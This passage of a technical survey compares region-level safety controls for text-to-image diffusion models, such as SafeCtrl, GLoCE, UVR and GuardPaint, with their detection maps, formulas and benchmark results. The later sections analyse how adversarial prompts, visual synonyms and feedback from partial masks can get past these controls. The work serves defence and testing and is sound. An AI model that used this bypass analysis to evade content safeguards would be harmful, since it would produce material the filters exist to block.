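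SafeCtrl's paper reports 126 NudeNet detections on I2P for Concept Replacer and 55 for SafeCtrl, but these counts should be compared with caution because at least some of the Concept Replacer figures probably come from a different base model. The image-quality scores listed for Concept Replacer on harmless prompts are identical to those in the earlier Concept Replacer paper, which used Stable Diffusion v1.4 as its reference. SafeCtrl runs on v2.1.

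### Detect-and-Guide: a map from the model's own attention

*Detect-and-Guide* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) finds unsafe regions by passing a special embedding, called guideline tokens, through Stable Diffusion v1.4's existing cross-attention layers and reading the resulting map. It needs no second network or extra trained layers. The guideline tokens are used only for detection, and the user's prompt guides the image as usual.

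Using the words "nude person" produced a map that spread into the background and highlighted a cat, perhaps because the model sometimes treats a cat as unclothed. Li and colleagues therefore optimised the embedding on eight generated images, five unsafe and three safe, while leaving the network unchanged. An automatic segmentation tool marked the exposed skin in the unsafe images, and the safe images had empty masks. The set mixed sculptures, paintings and photographs, and included dogs and cats to train the tokens not to respond to them.

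The map has values from 0 to 1, and the control uses two thresholds. Values of at least 0.5 count as a detected unsafe region. The edit mask is much wider and takes in everything from 0.01 up. Inside it, the control adds a term to classifier-free guidance, as Safe Latent Diffusion does:

ε̃ = ε(z) + s · [(ε(z, prompt) − ε(z)) − S · M · (ε(z, unsafe) − ε(z))]

Here "unsafe" stands for a short text describing the unwanted content, M is the edit mask and S is the strength of the correction at each position. (In the main experiments, M also excludes positions that an older guidance method, SEGA, would leave alone.)

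S depends on the size of the unsafe object and on the map's confidence:

S = 5 × (share of the picture that the object covers) × (a factor from 1 to 5 that rises with the map's value)

At full confidence, an object covering 20% of the picture gets a strength of 5 × 0.2 × 5 = 5, while one covering 2% gets 0.5, so the control corrects small objects far more gently. This is a deliberate compromise between suppressing unsafe content and preserving harmless pictures. When the researchers removed the size factor, NudeNet detections on I2P's sexual prompts fell by 97% instead of 92%, but pictures from harmless prompts differed more from the base model's, with FID rising from 23.7 to 38.6. When they removed only the confidence factor, detections fell by 54%.

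If the edit mask covers 80% of the image or more, the control sets S to zero and makes no correction at that step. This avoids needless changes early in generation, when the mask often covers almost the whole image because no object has formed yet. But the rule depends only on area, so with a threshold as low as 0.01, an unsafe close-up that fills the frame might also trigger it, and could keep triggering it after the object has formed. Tests of this control should include such close-ups.

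Detect-and-Guide starts correcting after about five of its 50 steps, far earlier than SafeCtrl's detector becomes accurate. Li and colleagues found that a map from a single step was good enough without averaging maps across steps. In what they call hard-to-erase cases, the unsafe image takes shape within the first few steps, and later guidance does little to change it. They attribute these cases to images that the model memorised in training. Nudity that appears late, such as a figure in a painting on a gallery wall, was easier to remove.

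Detect-and-Guide reduced detections from 1,070 to 86 on 931 sexual prompts from I2P, and AdvUnlearn reduced them to 10. But when a vision-language model rated how well pictures from harmless prompts matched their text, AdvUnlearn scored 0.54, compared with 0.72 for Detect-and-Guide and 0.70 for the base model.

### Detection in diffusion transformers

A detector for a diffusion transformer has to work with attention that mixes words and image patches in one operation. The closest counterpart to SafeCtrl for these models is the Unified Visual Safety Regulator (UVR), a safety control for FLUX that Yang, Li and colleagues presented in *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026). Several of them had also worked on Detect-and-Guide.

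UVR uses stored examples where SafeCtrl uses learned tokens. The researchers generate a few unsafe pictures, mark the unsafe areas with a segmentation tool, and save the attention outputs of those patches from the last denoising step. They call the saved vectors anchors. When someone later generates a picture, UVR compares each patch's attention output, O, with every anchor, o, and marks the patch as unsafe if

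average over anchors of (O · o)/√D ≥ τ

where D is the length of the vectors and τ is a threshold. Two example pictures, which gave 29 anchors, were enough. On 1,039 adversarial prompts, the share of unsafe images fell from 43.2% to 9.3%, and using eight example pictures only brought it down to 8.9%.

The raw mask tends to be patchy, so UVR keeps the main connected areas, drops isolated spots and widens the edges a little. It then weakens the marked patches' attention to the prompt, strengthens their attention to unmarked patches and, in the earliest steps only, mixes random noise into the core of the region. The noise has the largest effect when the picture comes from text alone, where 39.4% of images were unsafe without it. Skipping the mask cleanup also increased unsafe output, to 19.9% of images.

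Yang and colleagues reach a different conclusion from SafeCtrl's about when an unsafe region can be located. They measured attention in FLUX and found that the prompt dominates for the first three of 28 steps, after which patches attend mainly to each other. They report that UVR can already locate unsafe patches in those first steps. They support this with example masks and the drop in unsafe images, whereas SafeCtrl's curve measures how well the outline fits. Both results could be right, since a rough location may be available early and a good outline only later. UVR also needs an exact outline less because it widens its masks anyway. The models and detectors differ too, so the disagreement doesn't show which approach would work better on the same generator.

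UVR is less effective on concepts other than nudity. With text prompts alone, the share of pictures showing blood fell from 68% to 33.3%, and for weapons from 72% to 40%. Adding noise at every step brought nudity down to 0.8% with almost no change in CLIP score. However, CLIP score is too coarse to rule out visible damage, and Yang and colleagues limit the noise to early steps partly to avoid artifacts. Generation took 25 seconds when UVR intervened and 21 when it did not, compared with 19 for FLUX alone.

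In *What Concepts Lie Within?*, Zhang and colleagues look for risky words in FLUX prompts instead of risky image regions. FLUX has 57 blocks, each with 24 attention heads, which are parallel attention operations with their own weights. For each word, their control records how strongly the most responsive 5% of patches attend to it in each head, which gives a profile of 1,368 numbers. If the profile resembles those of known risky concepts more than those of safe ones, the control lowers that word's attention scores.

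Only a few heads seem to matter for any one concept. In tests on ordinary objects, the top 5% of heads accounted for 78.2% of the total response. In an example with nudity, switching off the word's influence in the most responsive 5% of heads removed the nudity, while switching it off in the least responsive 99% did not.

The control lowers a word's score for every patch and has no mask, so, like CALM, it selects by word rather than by region. Its edits often look local because a word such as "skin" draws most of its attention from patches of skin. On 100 explicit prompts, it cut the number of sexual images to 45.9% of the base model's, compared with 61.3% for EraseAnything, the best of the six other methods tested. On Qwen-Image the figure was 38.0%, which is some evidence that the approach also works on other diffusion transformers.

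*Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Azam, Rahmani and Akhtar, 2026) also works without an explicit mask. It trains a simple classifier for each attention head on attention maps from safe and unsafe examples. At every denoising step, the method makes five small adjustments to the current maps to lower the unsafe score, while penalising large departures from a safe reference, and then repeats the step with the adjusted maps. The maps link image patches to words and to other patches, so the changes can be local if the unsafe pattern is local.

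They tested this on a FLUX model with an add-on trained to bring nudity back. The share of I2P images with nudity fell from 56.3% to 39.6%, while the five other methods they tried ended between 47.2% and 59.4%. This is a much smaller improvement than UVR's, but the two are hard to compare because UVR started from a FLUX model that hadn't been altered to produce nudity.

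## Gating single patches and repairing the finished image

SafeCtrl, Concept Replacer and Detect-and-Guide all make a map of the picture and act where its values are high. A control can also act locally by testing each patch's vector separately, or by repairing the unsafe part once the picture is finished or nearly finished.

### GLoCE: a gate on every patch

Lee, Lim and Chun (2025) introduced a control called GLoCE in *Localized Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. It adds a small module after layers of the image network. For each patch, the module takes the layer's output vector X and returns

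f(X) = (1 − s(X)) · X + s(X) · (PX + b)

Here s(X) is the gate, a number between 0 and 1, and PX + b is a harmless replacement. At 0 the patch passes through unchanged, and at 1 the replacement takes over completely. SafeCtrl's blend has the same form, but GLoCE calculates the gate from the patch's own vector:

s(X) = σ(α(‖Vᵀ(X − β)‖² − γ))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The squared term is the patch's score, which measures how far its vector extends in the direction typical of the unwanted concept. Lee and colleagues get all four parameters from pictures that they generate with the model itself, so there is nothing to train and no one has to mark unsafe areas:

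- β is the average patch vector for a broader, harmless concept. For explicit content this is "a person", so subtracting β removes what nude figures have in common with people in general.
- V contains the main directions in which the unwanted concept differs from that broader one.
- γ is the threshold. The researchers generate pictures of a few similar concepts that the control should leave alone, and record the highest score that any patch reaches. They set γ to the average of these maxima plus τ1 times their variance.
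- α sets how sharply the gate opens around γ.

In the main experiments, V has only one direction. Lee and colleagues tried more in a test that erased 50 celebrities, and erasure got worse. A classifier still recognized the erased person in 1.17% of pictures when V had one direction and in 14.83% when it had sixteen. They suggest that extra directions also raise the scores of the similar concepts, which makes the erased concept harder to tell apart from them.

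The steepness comes from

α = (1/τ2) · ln(u/(1 − u))

For explicit content, GLoCE's settings are τ1 = 1.5, τ2 = τ1/1000 = 0.0015 and u = 0.99, which gives an α of about 3,060. The gate value then rises from 0.04 to 0.96 as a patch's score goes from 0.001 below γ to 0.001 above it. If γ is 1.40, a patch that extends 1.18 units in the chosen direction scores 1.18² = 1.39 and passes through unchanged, while one that extends 1.19 units scores 1.42 and gets the full replacement. With these settings, GLoCE almost never leaves a patch half suppressed, whereas SafeCtrl's mask can.

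A tester should check this steepness before relying on it. Another version of the paper sets τ2 to half of τ1, which would make α about 6 and leave the gate almost exactly half open at both of those scores. The two versions list the same test results under different values of τ2, so the difference may be a change in notation or a correction. The released code should show which value was used.

### What GLoCE puts in the patch

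The replacement uses a matrix P and a vector b:

P = η · V_map V_mapᵀ (I − V_tar V_tarᵀ)

b = η · μ_map − P μ_tar

"Tar" refers to the target concept and "map" to the substitute. The bracket removes the part of the vector along the target's 16 main directions. The next factor keeps only the part along the substitute's two main directions, and b moves the result to the substitute's average vector, μ_map. The scale η sets the strength of the substitute.

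For example, suppose a patch vector is (4, 1, 2), with entries for the target, the substitute and everything else. Suppose also that η is 1 and the target's average is zero. Removing the target gives (0, 1, 2), and keeping only the substitute's direction gives (0, 1, 0). If the substitute's average is (0, 3, 0), the patch ends up as (0, 4, 0). The "everything else" entry is also lost, so a patch that triggers the gate by mistake loses more than the unsafe part of its content.

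For explicit content, the substitute is "black modest clothes" and η is 5. NudeNet made 743 detections in the unprotected model's I2P pictures. GLoCE cut this to 77 with η at 1 and to 8 with η at 5. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a large η makes pictures follow their prompts less closely, although the CLIP score on everyday captions fell only from 31.34 to 30.95. The TIFA results for global controls showed that the CLIP score can fail to detect much of this kind of loss.

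Each module handles one concept. To cover nudity, Lee and colleagues used 12 modules in parallel, each built from a different phrase. In each patch, only the module with the highest gate value acts. Together, the 12 modules increase the model's parameter count by about 0.13%. In their tests, eight sample pictures per concept worked about as well as 32.

Tests with two people in one picture give the best evidence that the edits stay local. Each prompt named two celebrities, and GLoCE had to erase one of them. With Elon Musk as the target, a classifier recognized him in 0.67% of pictures and the other person in 95.33%. MACE, a global control, erased him every time, but the classifier recognized the other person in only 70.67% of pictures. The gate maps on Lee and colleagues' project page also follow the target's area across layers and denoising steps, though these are selected examples.

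GLoCE was less precise on Stable Diffusion 3, a diffusion transformer. With Barack Obama as the target, the classifier still recognized him in 9.64% of pictures and recognized the other person in 75.90%. ESD, an older method that retrains the network, did far worse, leaving the other person recognizable in only 2.47%.

The gate keeps GLoCE's edits local. Without it, erasing one person degrades the other people in the picture much more. GLoCE can also erase an artist's style, even though a style covers the whole picture, presumably because the gate then opens almost everywhere.

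### NLCE: one global stage and two local ones

GLoCE has trouble erasing concepts that closely resemble others. In *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) tested it on flower types and dog breeds. After GLoCE was used to erase camellias, a classifier still recognized them in 92% of the images generated from prompts for camellias. The figure for Chesapeake Bay retrievers was 84%. The way GLoCE sets the threshold γ may be the cause. If the harmless comparison images look almost the same as the target, the threshold ends up so high that the target's patches rarely reach it.

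Their own three-stage control, NLCE, reduced these figures to 12% and 16% and preserved the other flowers and breeds better.

The first stage weakens the concept in the matrices that turn the prompt's token vectors into keys and values for cross-attention. NLCE multiplies both matrices by

A = (I − b · F) + g · N · F

F picks out the part of a vector that lies along the target concept's directions, and N does the same for a set of related concepts that should survive. The setting b controls how much of the target to remove, and g controls how much of the removed part to put back in the form of its neighbors. F doesn't treat all the target's directions equally. It gives each one a weight

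λ = a · r / ((a − 1) · r + 1)

where r is the direction's share of the concept's total variation and a is another setting. If a were 5, a direction with 80% of the variation would get a weight of 0.95 and one with 20% would get 0.56. With b at 1, NLCE would therefore remove nearly all of the dominant direction and about half of the weaker one.

NLCE finds the neighbors automatically by searching a large pool, such as Wikipedia titles, for similar concepts. It drops obscure and abstract entries and ranks the rest by how much their pictures resemble the target's. The search can fail badly when a name is ambiguous. For the dog breed "Chow", it returned unrelated names, including the businessman Shou Zi Chew, and the erasure failed. Searching for "Chow (Dog Breed)" returned other dog breeds.

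The first stage is global, since the edited matrices affect every word and every patch. Shi and colleagues considered editing only the target words' vectors, but found the global edit more reliable because the concept could otherwise return through attention to other words.

In the second stage, NLCE looks for what remains of the concept. It runs the U-Net twice at each denoising step. Before using the attention maps from the first run, it checks which tokens in the user's prompt still have a large component along the concept's directions. For each patch, it adds up the attention that goes to those tokens:

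G(x, y) = total attention from the patch at (x, y) to the tokens that still carry the concept

In the second run, it multiplies the patch's attention to each of these tokens by 1 − G, so the correction is strongest where the concept is most concentrated. If two such tokens have weights of 0.5 and 0.2 in one patch, G is 0.7 and the weights drop to 0.15 and 0.06. In a patch where the same tokens have a combined weight of only 0.1, they keep 90% of it.

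The third stage enlarges G to match the size of selected layers and zeroes the features of any patch whose value in G exceeds a threshold. NLCE doesn't replace these features, so later layers presumably fill in the patch using the surrounding patches and the rest of the prompt.

Both local stages depend on the words of the prompt because NLCE, unlike SafeCtrl's detector, builds its map from attention to particular prompt words. If no token passes the check, G is zero everywhere and the second and third stages do nothing.

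NLCE depends on the prompt even more when it has several concepts to erase. It prepares one matrix A for each concept, then matches the prompt against the concepts by wording and by vector similarity and multiplies together only the matrices that match. GLoCE makes this choice separately for every patch. Matching against the prompt helps with ordinary requests, because a prompt about tulips doesn't pass through the edits for ten other flowers. With ten dog breeds erased, the classifier recognized a target breed in 26.8% of NLCE's pictures and 78% of GLoCE's. But if the matching step misses a concept, that concept doesn't get even the global correction.

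Not all of NLCE's results come from its local stages. When Shi and colleagues added the stages one at a time, the first was enough for some categories of nudity on I2P, while others needed the second or third. For dog breeds, the third stage rarely activated. A tester who wants to know whether acting on regions helps should run the first stage alone as a comparison.

NLCE also leaves some nudity in difficult cases at its balanced settings. Shi and colleagues suggest increasing b and reducing g, though this lowers picture quality. Speed is a smaller concern, with each picture taking 5.0 seconds, compared with 4.1 for GLoCE and 2.3 for UCE, which edits the weights beforehand. *Localized-Attention-Guided Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* describes the same three stages under the name LACE and is apparently an earlier version, so the two should probably count as one design in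 comparisons.

### Disciplined Diffusion: find the region afterwards and blur it

Disciplined Diffusion works on the finished picture and leaves the generator unchanged. It first scores the prompt to determine whether the picture needs further processing. Zhang and colleagues pass the prompt's CLIP vector through a small network trained to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, then retrieve the 11 nearest stored examples of each kind. A second small network turns the distances to the two groups into the prompt's score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

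They chose 11 neighbors by experiment. With only one, the score was unreliable. For example, the nearest neighbor of one harmless prompt was an explicit concept because the prompt contained a suggestive word. With 20 or more, the extra neighbors had little to do with the prompt.

If the score indicates a harmless prompt, the user gets the ordinary picture. Otherwise, the control generates a provisional picture, which the user never sees, and processes it as follows:

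1. It combines the harmful examples nearest to the prompt into one reference vector, giving the closest ones the most weight.
2. It encodes the provisional picture as a latent and divides it into a grid of N by N patches.
3. It adds random noise to one patch, decodes the result and measures how similar the new picture's CLIP vector is to the reference. It repeats this for every patch.
4. It turns the drops in similarity into a mask.
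5. It blurs the picture inside the mask and leaves the rest as it was.

The value for the patch in row i and column j is

Δ_ij = max(0, similarity of the original picture − similarity with patch (i, j) disturbed)

Suppose the provisional picture has a similarity of 0.30 to the reference. A patch of sky scores 0 if adding noise to it leaves the similarity at 0.30, and a patch of exposed skin scores 0.06 if adding noise to it lowers the similarity to 0.24. This directly measures how much each patch affects the similarity, without access to the generator's attention. The weak point is the comparison in step 3, because the reference comes from the small network's output while the picture's vector comes straight from CLIP. The network is trained to separate harmful from harmless text, and nothing in that training keeps its output aligned with CLIP's picture vectors.

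To make the mask, Zhang and colleagues use Otsu's method, a standard way to separate light from dark areas in an image. It tries every possible threshold and picks the one that maximizes

a₀ · a₁ · (μ₀ − μ₁)²

where a₀ and a₁ are the shares of patches below and above the threshold, and μ₀ and μ₁ are the two groups' average values. Take four patches with values of 0, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.06. Splitting them in the middle gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05² = 0.000625, while splitting off either the lowest or the highest patch gives 0.0003. The method therefore marks the top two.

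The threshold adapts to each picture, so nobody has to tune it. But the method divides the patches into two groups whenever their values differ. So if the prompt score flags a harmless request, the method will almost certainly blur part of the picture, even if nothing in it is unsafe.

The disturbance test takes N² decodings, or 256 for a 16-by-16 grid. A decoding takes much less compute than a full run of the generator, and the test runs only on flagged prompts. A coarser grid is faster, but it blurs a larger area around a small target.

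Two inconsistencies make it hard to know exactly what Zhang and colleagues tested. First, their equation treats a low prompt score as unsafe, so raising the threshold should flag more prompts. But in their threshold experiment, raising it from 0.05 to 0.25 reduced the share of flagged I2P prompts from 98% to 91%, as would happen if high scores were unsafe. Anyone who rebuilt the control from the equation could therefore reverse the gate.

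The other inconsistency affects the output. The method blurs the marked area, yet Zhang and colleagues describe their example outputs as plausible alternative pictures with no blurring, including one in which two partly nude figures have become fully clothed. A Gaussian blur can't add clothes, so the system behind the examples must have done something else, perhaps steering the generator. A tester should check the actual code's outputs before deciding whether this control counts as repair after generation.

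### GuardPaint: repaint the region and check the result

GuardPaint replaces the unsafe area with new content and keeps the change only if it passes several checks. Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues (2026) apply it shortly before the picture is finished. They found that recognizable structures usually appear after 70–80% of denoising. This is fairly consistent with results for SafeCtrl, whose detector becomes accurate in roughly the last ten of 50 steps.

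At selected steps after that point, GuardPaint decodes the latent into a picture and passes it to an "auditor", a network that also receives the prompt and the current step. The auditor estimates how likely the picture is to be unsafe, classifies it as safe, nudity or violence, and produces a map of the risky areas. GuardPaint starts a repair if the unsafe probability is at least 0.40 or the classification is nudity or violence.

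The control therefore examines the picture whatever the prompt, whereas Disciplined Diffusion skips the picture if the prompt's score is in the harmless range. But on held-out pictures, the auditor recognized 89% of the violent ones and only 78% of those with nudity. These figures measure its agreement with labels from a vision-language model, and they may overstate how often GuardPaint misses nudity, because the auditor's probability can trigger a repair even when its classification is wrong.

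The mask covers the part of the risk map above its 85th percentile, with softened edges. Before any widening, this is about 15% of the image, regardless of how much of the image is unsafe. Repairing a small unsafe object would therefore also change some of its surroundings, and a figure that filled half the frame would need a much wider mask or several rounds of repair.

GuardPaint then uses an inpainting model based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 to produce five candidate repairs. A small policy network chooses different settings for each, such as how far to widen the mask and how closely to follow the prompt. The inpainting model also receives the user's prompt, so it could redraw the unsafe content. To discourage this, Dhoot and colleagues trained it in two rounds, first on unsafe prompts and masked pictures paired with safe completions, then on examples labeled safe or unsafe.

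The auditor gives each candidate a value:

u = max(0, S − S₀ − 0.01) · [P passes] · [F passes] · B

S is the candidate's safety score and S₀ is the unedited picture's safety score. P measures visual quality, including any visible seam around the repair, and F measures how well the picture still matches the prompt. Each bracket is 1 if the candidate reaches the required level and 0 otherwise. B is the auditor's confidence that the repair has suppressed the unsafe content. The candidate with the highest value is selected, provided that value is above zero.

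Suppose the unedited picture has a safety score of 0.40. One candidate scores 0.90 but has an obvious seam, so its value is 0. Another scores 0.70, passes both checks and has a B of 0.8, so its value is (0.70 − 0.40 − 0.01) × 0.8 = 0.23. GuardPaint keeps the second candidate even though the auditor gives the first a higher safety score.

If every candidate fails, the unedited picture continues through the remaining steps. This protects harmless pictures from bad repairs, but it also means a picture the auditor has just flagged can reach the user. The check on F makes this more likely, since a repair that removes what an unsafe prompt asked for will tend to match that prompt less well. Dhoot and colleagues lower the required levels toward the end of denoising, which should help. But they don't require the winner to reach any fixed level of safety, so an edit that passes the other checks can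 win by improving the score by just over 0.01. Later audits may then repair the picture further.

The same auditor finds the unsafe area and checks the repairs. If it can't detect some kind of unsafe content, it is unlikely to flag a repair that leaves that content in place. A tester therefore needs a judge that is independent of the auditor.

The winning repair still has to go back into the unfinished picture. For models with a U-Net, GuardPaint adjusts the vector of the empty prompt over ten small optimization steps until the model can reproduce the repair, then blends the result into the latent inside the mask. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, it encodes the repair and adds the amount of noise that belongs to the current step:

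ẑ_t = (1 − t) · ẑ₀ + t · ε

Here ẑ₀ is the encoded repair, ε is random noise and t runs from 1 at the start of denoising to 0 at the end. Once t is below 0.25, the method blends in the repair without adding noise.

GuardPaint is easier to move to a new generator because its auditor works on decoded pictures, so it doesn't need a new detector for each generator's attention layers. An ordinary request requires one auditor pass at each audited step. For each region that needs repair, a flagged request requires five inpainting runs and five more auditor passes.

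### The designs compared

The table sets these four designs beside SafeCtrl, Concept Replacer, Detect-and-Guide and UVR, the control for FLUX.

| Design | What triggers it | What it reads to find the region | When it acts | What it puts in place of the unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeCtrl | No separate trigger; the mask sets the strength at each patch | Image features, compared with learned unsafe tokens | Mainly late in denoising | The output of attention matrices trained to favor safe pictures |
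| Concept Replacer | Its detector finds the concept | Attention maps from a fine-tuned copy of the U-Net | From about noise level 666 of 1,000 | Whatever the operator's replacement prompt describes |
| Detect-and-Guide | A map value of at least 0.5 | The model's own cross-attention to optimized tokens | From about step 5 of 50 | Whatever the model draws when guided away from the unsafe text |
| UVR | A patch is similar enough to stored unsafe examples | The patch's attention output | From the first steps | Content based more on unmarked patches and less on the prompt |
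| GLoCE | A patch's score exceeds γ | The patch's own vector after a layer | Throughout denoising | A substitute concept, such as "black modest clothes" |
| NLCE | For several concepts, a match in the prompt; for the local stages, leftover attention | Attention to prompt tokens that still carry the concept | Throughout denoising | Zeroed features, which later layers fill in |
| Disciplined Diffusion | The prompt score | The drop in similarity to unsafe concepts when noise disturbs a patch | After generation | A blur, according to the method |
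| GuardPaint | The auditor flags a nearly finished picture | A risk map of the decoded picture | After about 70–80% of denoising | A repainted area, if a candidate passes the checks |

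## Why a region-level control might be harder to bypass, and where it can fail

The argument that a region-level control should resist adversarial prompts rests on three premises. The control works from the image as it forms, so disguising the words in a prompt should not help. It returns a picture instead of a refusal, so an attacker learns less from each attempt. Its edits are also mild enough to leave on for every request, so an attacker has no trigger to avoid.

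Each premise is partly true, but none holds for every region-level design, and some global controls have the same advantages. Region-level controls also have their own weakness, because they don't suppress an unsafe region at all if the detector misses it.

### Working from the image instead of the words

The best evidence that looking past the words helps comes from visual synonyms, which Huang, Zhang and colleagues study in *AEGIS* (2026). A visual synonym is a prompt that reads as harmless but produces a picture resembling a prohibited one. In terms of the text encoder E, it satisfies

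cos(E(synonym), E(harmless)) − cos(E(synonym), E(explicit)) ≥ δ

so its vector is closer to that of a similar harmless prompt than to that of an openly unsafe one, by at least δ. A filter that works from the text has little to go on.

A control can find unsafe content inside the generator even when the prompt's wording seems harmless. Huang and colleagues compared the model's internal activations at each denoising step with those from an openly unsafe reference prompt. Activations for visual synonyms resembled those for harmless prompts early on, but moved toward those for unsafe prompts partway through denoising. About 10% of the attention heads accounted for nearly 70% of the unsafe signal. For violence, 96 of the 100 strongest responses in the top five heads came from unsafe pictures, compared with 19 of 100 in five random heads.

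Their own control, also called AEGIS, changes the output v of those heads:

v_new = v − α · ω · ‖v‖ · a

Here a is the direction of the unsafe reference and α sets the strength of the correction. The gate ω rises from 0 to 1 as v becomes more similar to a, so harmless pictures should get little correction. The table gives some of the reported attack success rates for nudity on Stable Diffusion v1.4.

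| Control | What it changes | Ring-A-Bell (%) | Visual synonyms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 94 | 98 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong setting | Guidance during denoising | 82 | 55 |
| SafeGuider | Prompt vectors | 22 | 37 |
| SafeGen | Self-attention layers | 23 | 24 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 1 | 17 |
| AEGIS | Selected attention heads | 9 | 3 |

*Disciplined Diffusion* describes SafeGen as suppressing explicit regions independently of the text. SafeGen did somewhat worse on visual synonyms and much worse on Ring-A-Bell than AdvUnlearn, which changes only the text encoder. This suggests that ignoring the prompt's wording is not enough to resist adversarial prompts. SafeGen did keep a better CLIP score than AdvUnlearn on harmless prompts.

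Training data seems to explain much of the difference. Huang and colleagues used visual synonyms to choose AEGIS's heads, which gave it an advantage in this test. When they trained AdvUnlearn on visual synonyms too, its rate fell from 17% to zero, and its CLIP score and FID improved.

A white-box attack designed to avoid activating AEGIS's heads also had a success rate near zero. However, the attack optimised only for low activation in those heads and closeness to the original prompt, and did not directly reward unsafe pictures. As the attack put more weight on avoiding the heads, the prompts drifted far from the originals, so some pictures may have become harmless for that reason alone.

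AEGIS has no mask, so it is also evidence that a control can work from the forming image without acting on regions. *Concept Removal Guidance* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes another such control. At each step, it uses the model's noise predictions to estimate how strongly an unwanted concept is present, then applies just enough guidance to reduce the concept's presence to a target level.

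Conversely, some region-level controls still depend on the prompt. Disciplined Diffusion searches the picture only if the prompt's score is suspicious, and NLCE's local stages need a token that still carries the concept. A subtler case is EBSG, which Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. EBSG finds unsafe regions with both text and example images, specifically to catch metaphorical prompts that avoid unsafe words. But it starts looking for regions only after this score passes a threshold:

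cos(ε(z, prompt) − ε(z), ε(z, unsafe text) − ε(z))

The score compares how the user's prompt and a text description of the harm each change the predicted noise. A metaphor can still trigger the control if it changes the noise in the same direction as the description does. Otherwise, the control never uses the example images.

A prompt-level trigger isn't necessarily weak, though. *Semantic Surgery* (2025) describes a control that activates when the prompt's vector is similar enough to the erased concept. The white-box attack UnlearnDiffAtk had a 0.0% success rate against it. The proposed explanation is that an attacker would need a prompt that produces an image of the concept but whose vector stays below the similarity threshold. Visual synonyms come close to meeting both conditions, so they would be a harder test.

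### What an attacker can learn without a refusal

An edited picture can reveal more to an attacker than a refusal does.

A refusal gives an attacker at most one bit of information, while a visible mask on a 16-by-16 grid could in principle give up to 256, one per patch. Real masks give far less because neighbouring patches tend to be masked together, but an attacker can still see which patches were blurred and infer which part of the request probably triggered the control.

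Partial suppression may be even more useful to an attacker. A filter gives the same refusal no matter how close a prompt came to getting through. With a soft mask like SafeCtrl's, the unsafe content may become gradually more visible as the prompts get closer to working, which would give an automated search feedback for improving them.

A plausible replacement makes a control's intervention less noticeable than a blur does. If SafeCtrl turns a ghost into a snowman, the user may not realise that anything was changed. Someone with the base model can check by generating the unprotected picture from the same seed and comparing the two, but customers of a service with a private model don't have that option.

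The operator can also learn from these attempts. In Semantic Surgery's tests, failed attacks consistently produced a high concept score even when the image was badly degraded, so a service could log those scores as signs of probing. A service with a region-level control could likewise log its detections and limit accounts that trigger it repeatedly, without telling the user which request was responsible.

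### Leaving the control on for every request

A control that runs on every request has no separate trigger for an attacker to avoid. Running it on every request is practical only if it does little harm to ordinary pictures.

SafeCtrl appears to meet that condition. On captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, Zhang and colleagues report a CLIP score of 31.30, compared with 31.53 for the base model. FID rose slightly, from 14.87 to 15.18. As with the global controls, these measures may understate how much the control degrades the model's output.

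Disciplined Diffusion doesn't work as well without its prompt score. When Zhang and colleagues ran its region search on every request, the CLIP score on harmless captions fell from 24.45 to 23.60. This is unsurprising, since the method nearly always finds something to blur. Nudity removal on adversarial prompts also fell, from 92.8% to 65.2%, which is harder to explain. In a separate test, the prompt score sent 98–99% of such prompts to the region search, so removing it should have changed little. The version without the score may also have lost the harmful examples that the search uses for comparison.

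SAGE's edited text encoder also runs on every request, and it lowered TIFA scores very little, so region-level controls are not the only ones mild enough to leave on.

### What happens when the detector misses

If d is the share of unsafe images in which a region-level control finds the unsafe area, and s is the share of those in which suppression works, then

share that gets through = 1 − d · s

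As a hypothetical example, if a region-level control detects 95% of unsafe images and successfully suppresses the unsafe region in 95% of those, it stops about 90% of unsafe images (0.95 × 0.95) and lets about 10% through. If an attack cuts detection to 60% and leaves suppression unchanged, 43% get through. A control that suppresses the whole image with 95% success would let 5% through in both cases, because it doesn't depend on detection.

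This comparison is a little unfair to region-level control, because an attack could also lower the 95% for whole-image suppression. The two controls would leak equally if that figure fell to 57%. Many region-level controls also check the picture at several steps. Three independent checks at 60% each would find 1 − 0.4³ = 94% of unsafe areas. But the checks all run on the same developing picture, so whatever hides an unsafe area at one step may well hide it at the next.

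A region-level control is more likely to fail when an image has more than one unsafe region. If an image has two and the control has an independent 90% chance of handling each, about 19% of such images will still contain at least one.

The second stage can limit how well the whole control works. Disciplined Diffusion's prompt score flagged 98–99% of the SneakyPrompt prompts, but Stable Diffusion's safety checker still classified 18–24% of the resulting pictures as harmful. Most of those pictures must have come from prompts that the score had flagged.

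### What the mask gains and loses

To isolate the effect of acting locally, two experiments removed the mask or gate and kept the rest of the control. Neither used adversarial prompts.

Zhang and colleagues applied SafeCtrl's suppression to the whole image instead of the masked area. They counted NudeNet's detections on I2P and measured FID.

Lee and colleagues removed GLoCE's gate in a test that erased 50 celebrities from pictures showing one of them beside someone else.

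| Control | Unsafe or unwanted content left | Effect on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| SafeCtrl with mask | 55 detections | FID 12.14 |
| SafeCtrl without mask | 48 detections | FID 20.69 |
| GLoCE with gate | 1.17% of targets recognisable | 95.17% of other people recognisable |
| GLoCE without gate | 0.67% of targets recognisable | 74.83% of other people recognisable |

In both cases, acting locally preserved much more of the picture and removed slightly less of the target. GLoCE's test had 600 prompts, so 1.17% and 0.67% are seven pictures and four, a difference of only three. The gain in preservation is much more certain, because the other person was still recognisable in about 122 more pictures. These results are good evidence that locality improves fidelity, but they are no evidence that locality itself makes a control harder to bypass.

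A third experiment did use adversarial prompts, and the mask mostly helped. *ASCG* (Kil, Park and colleagues, 2026) guides Stable Diffusion v1.4 with a classifier that reads the latent during generation. It builds the mask with Grad-CAM, which traces a classifier's output back to places in an image. The control then pushes strongly away from nudity inside the mask and weakly outside it. It can also skip steps where the classifier finds little sign of harm.

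The table gives the share of pictures that a vision-language model classified as containing no nudity or only partial nudity, so higher is better. All three prompt sets come from attacks on other systems.

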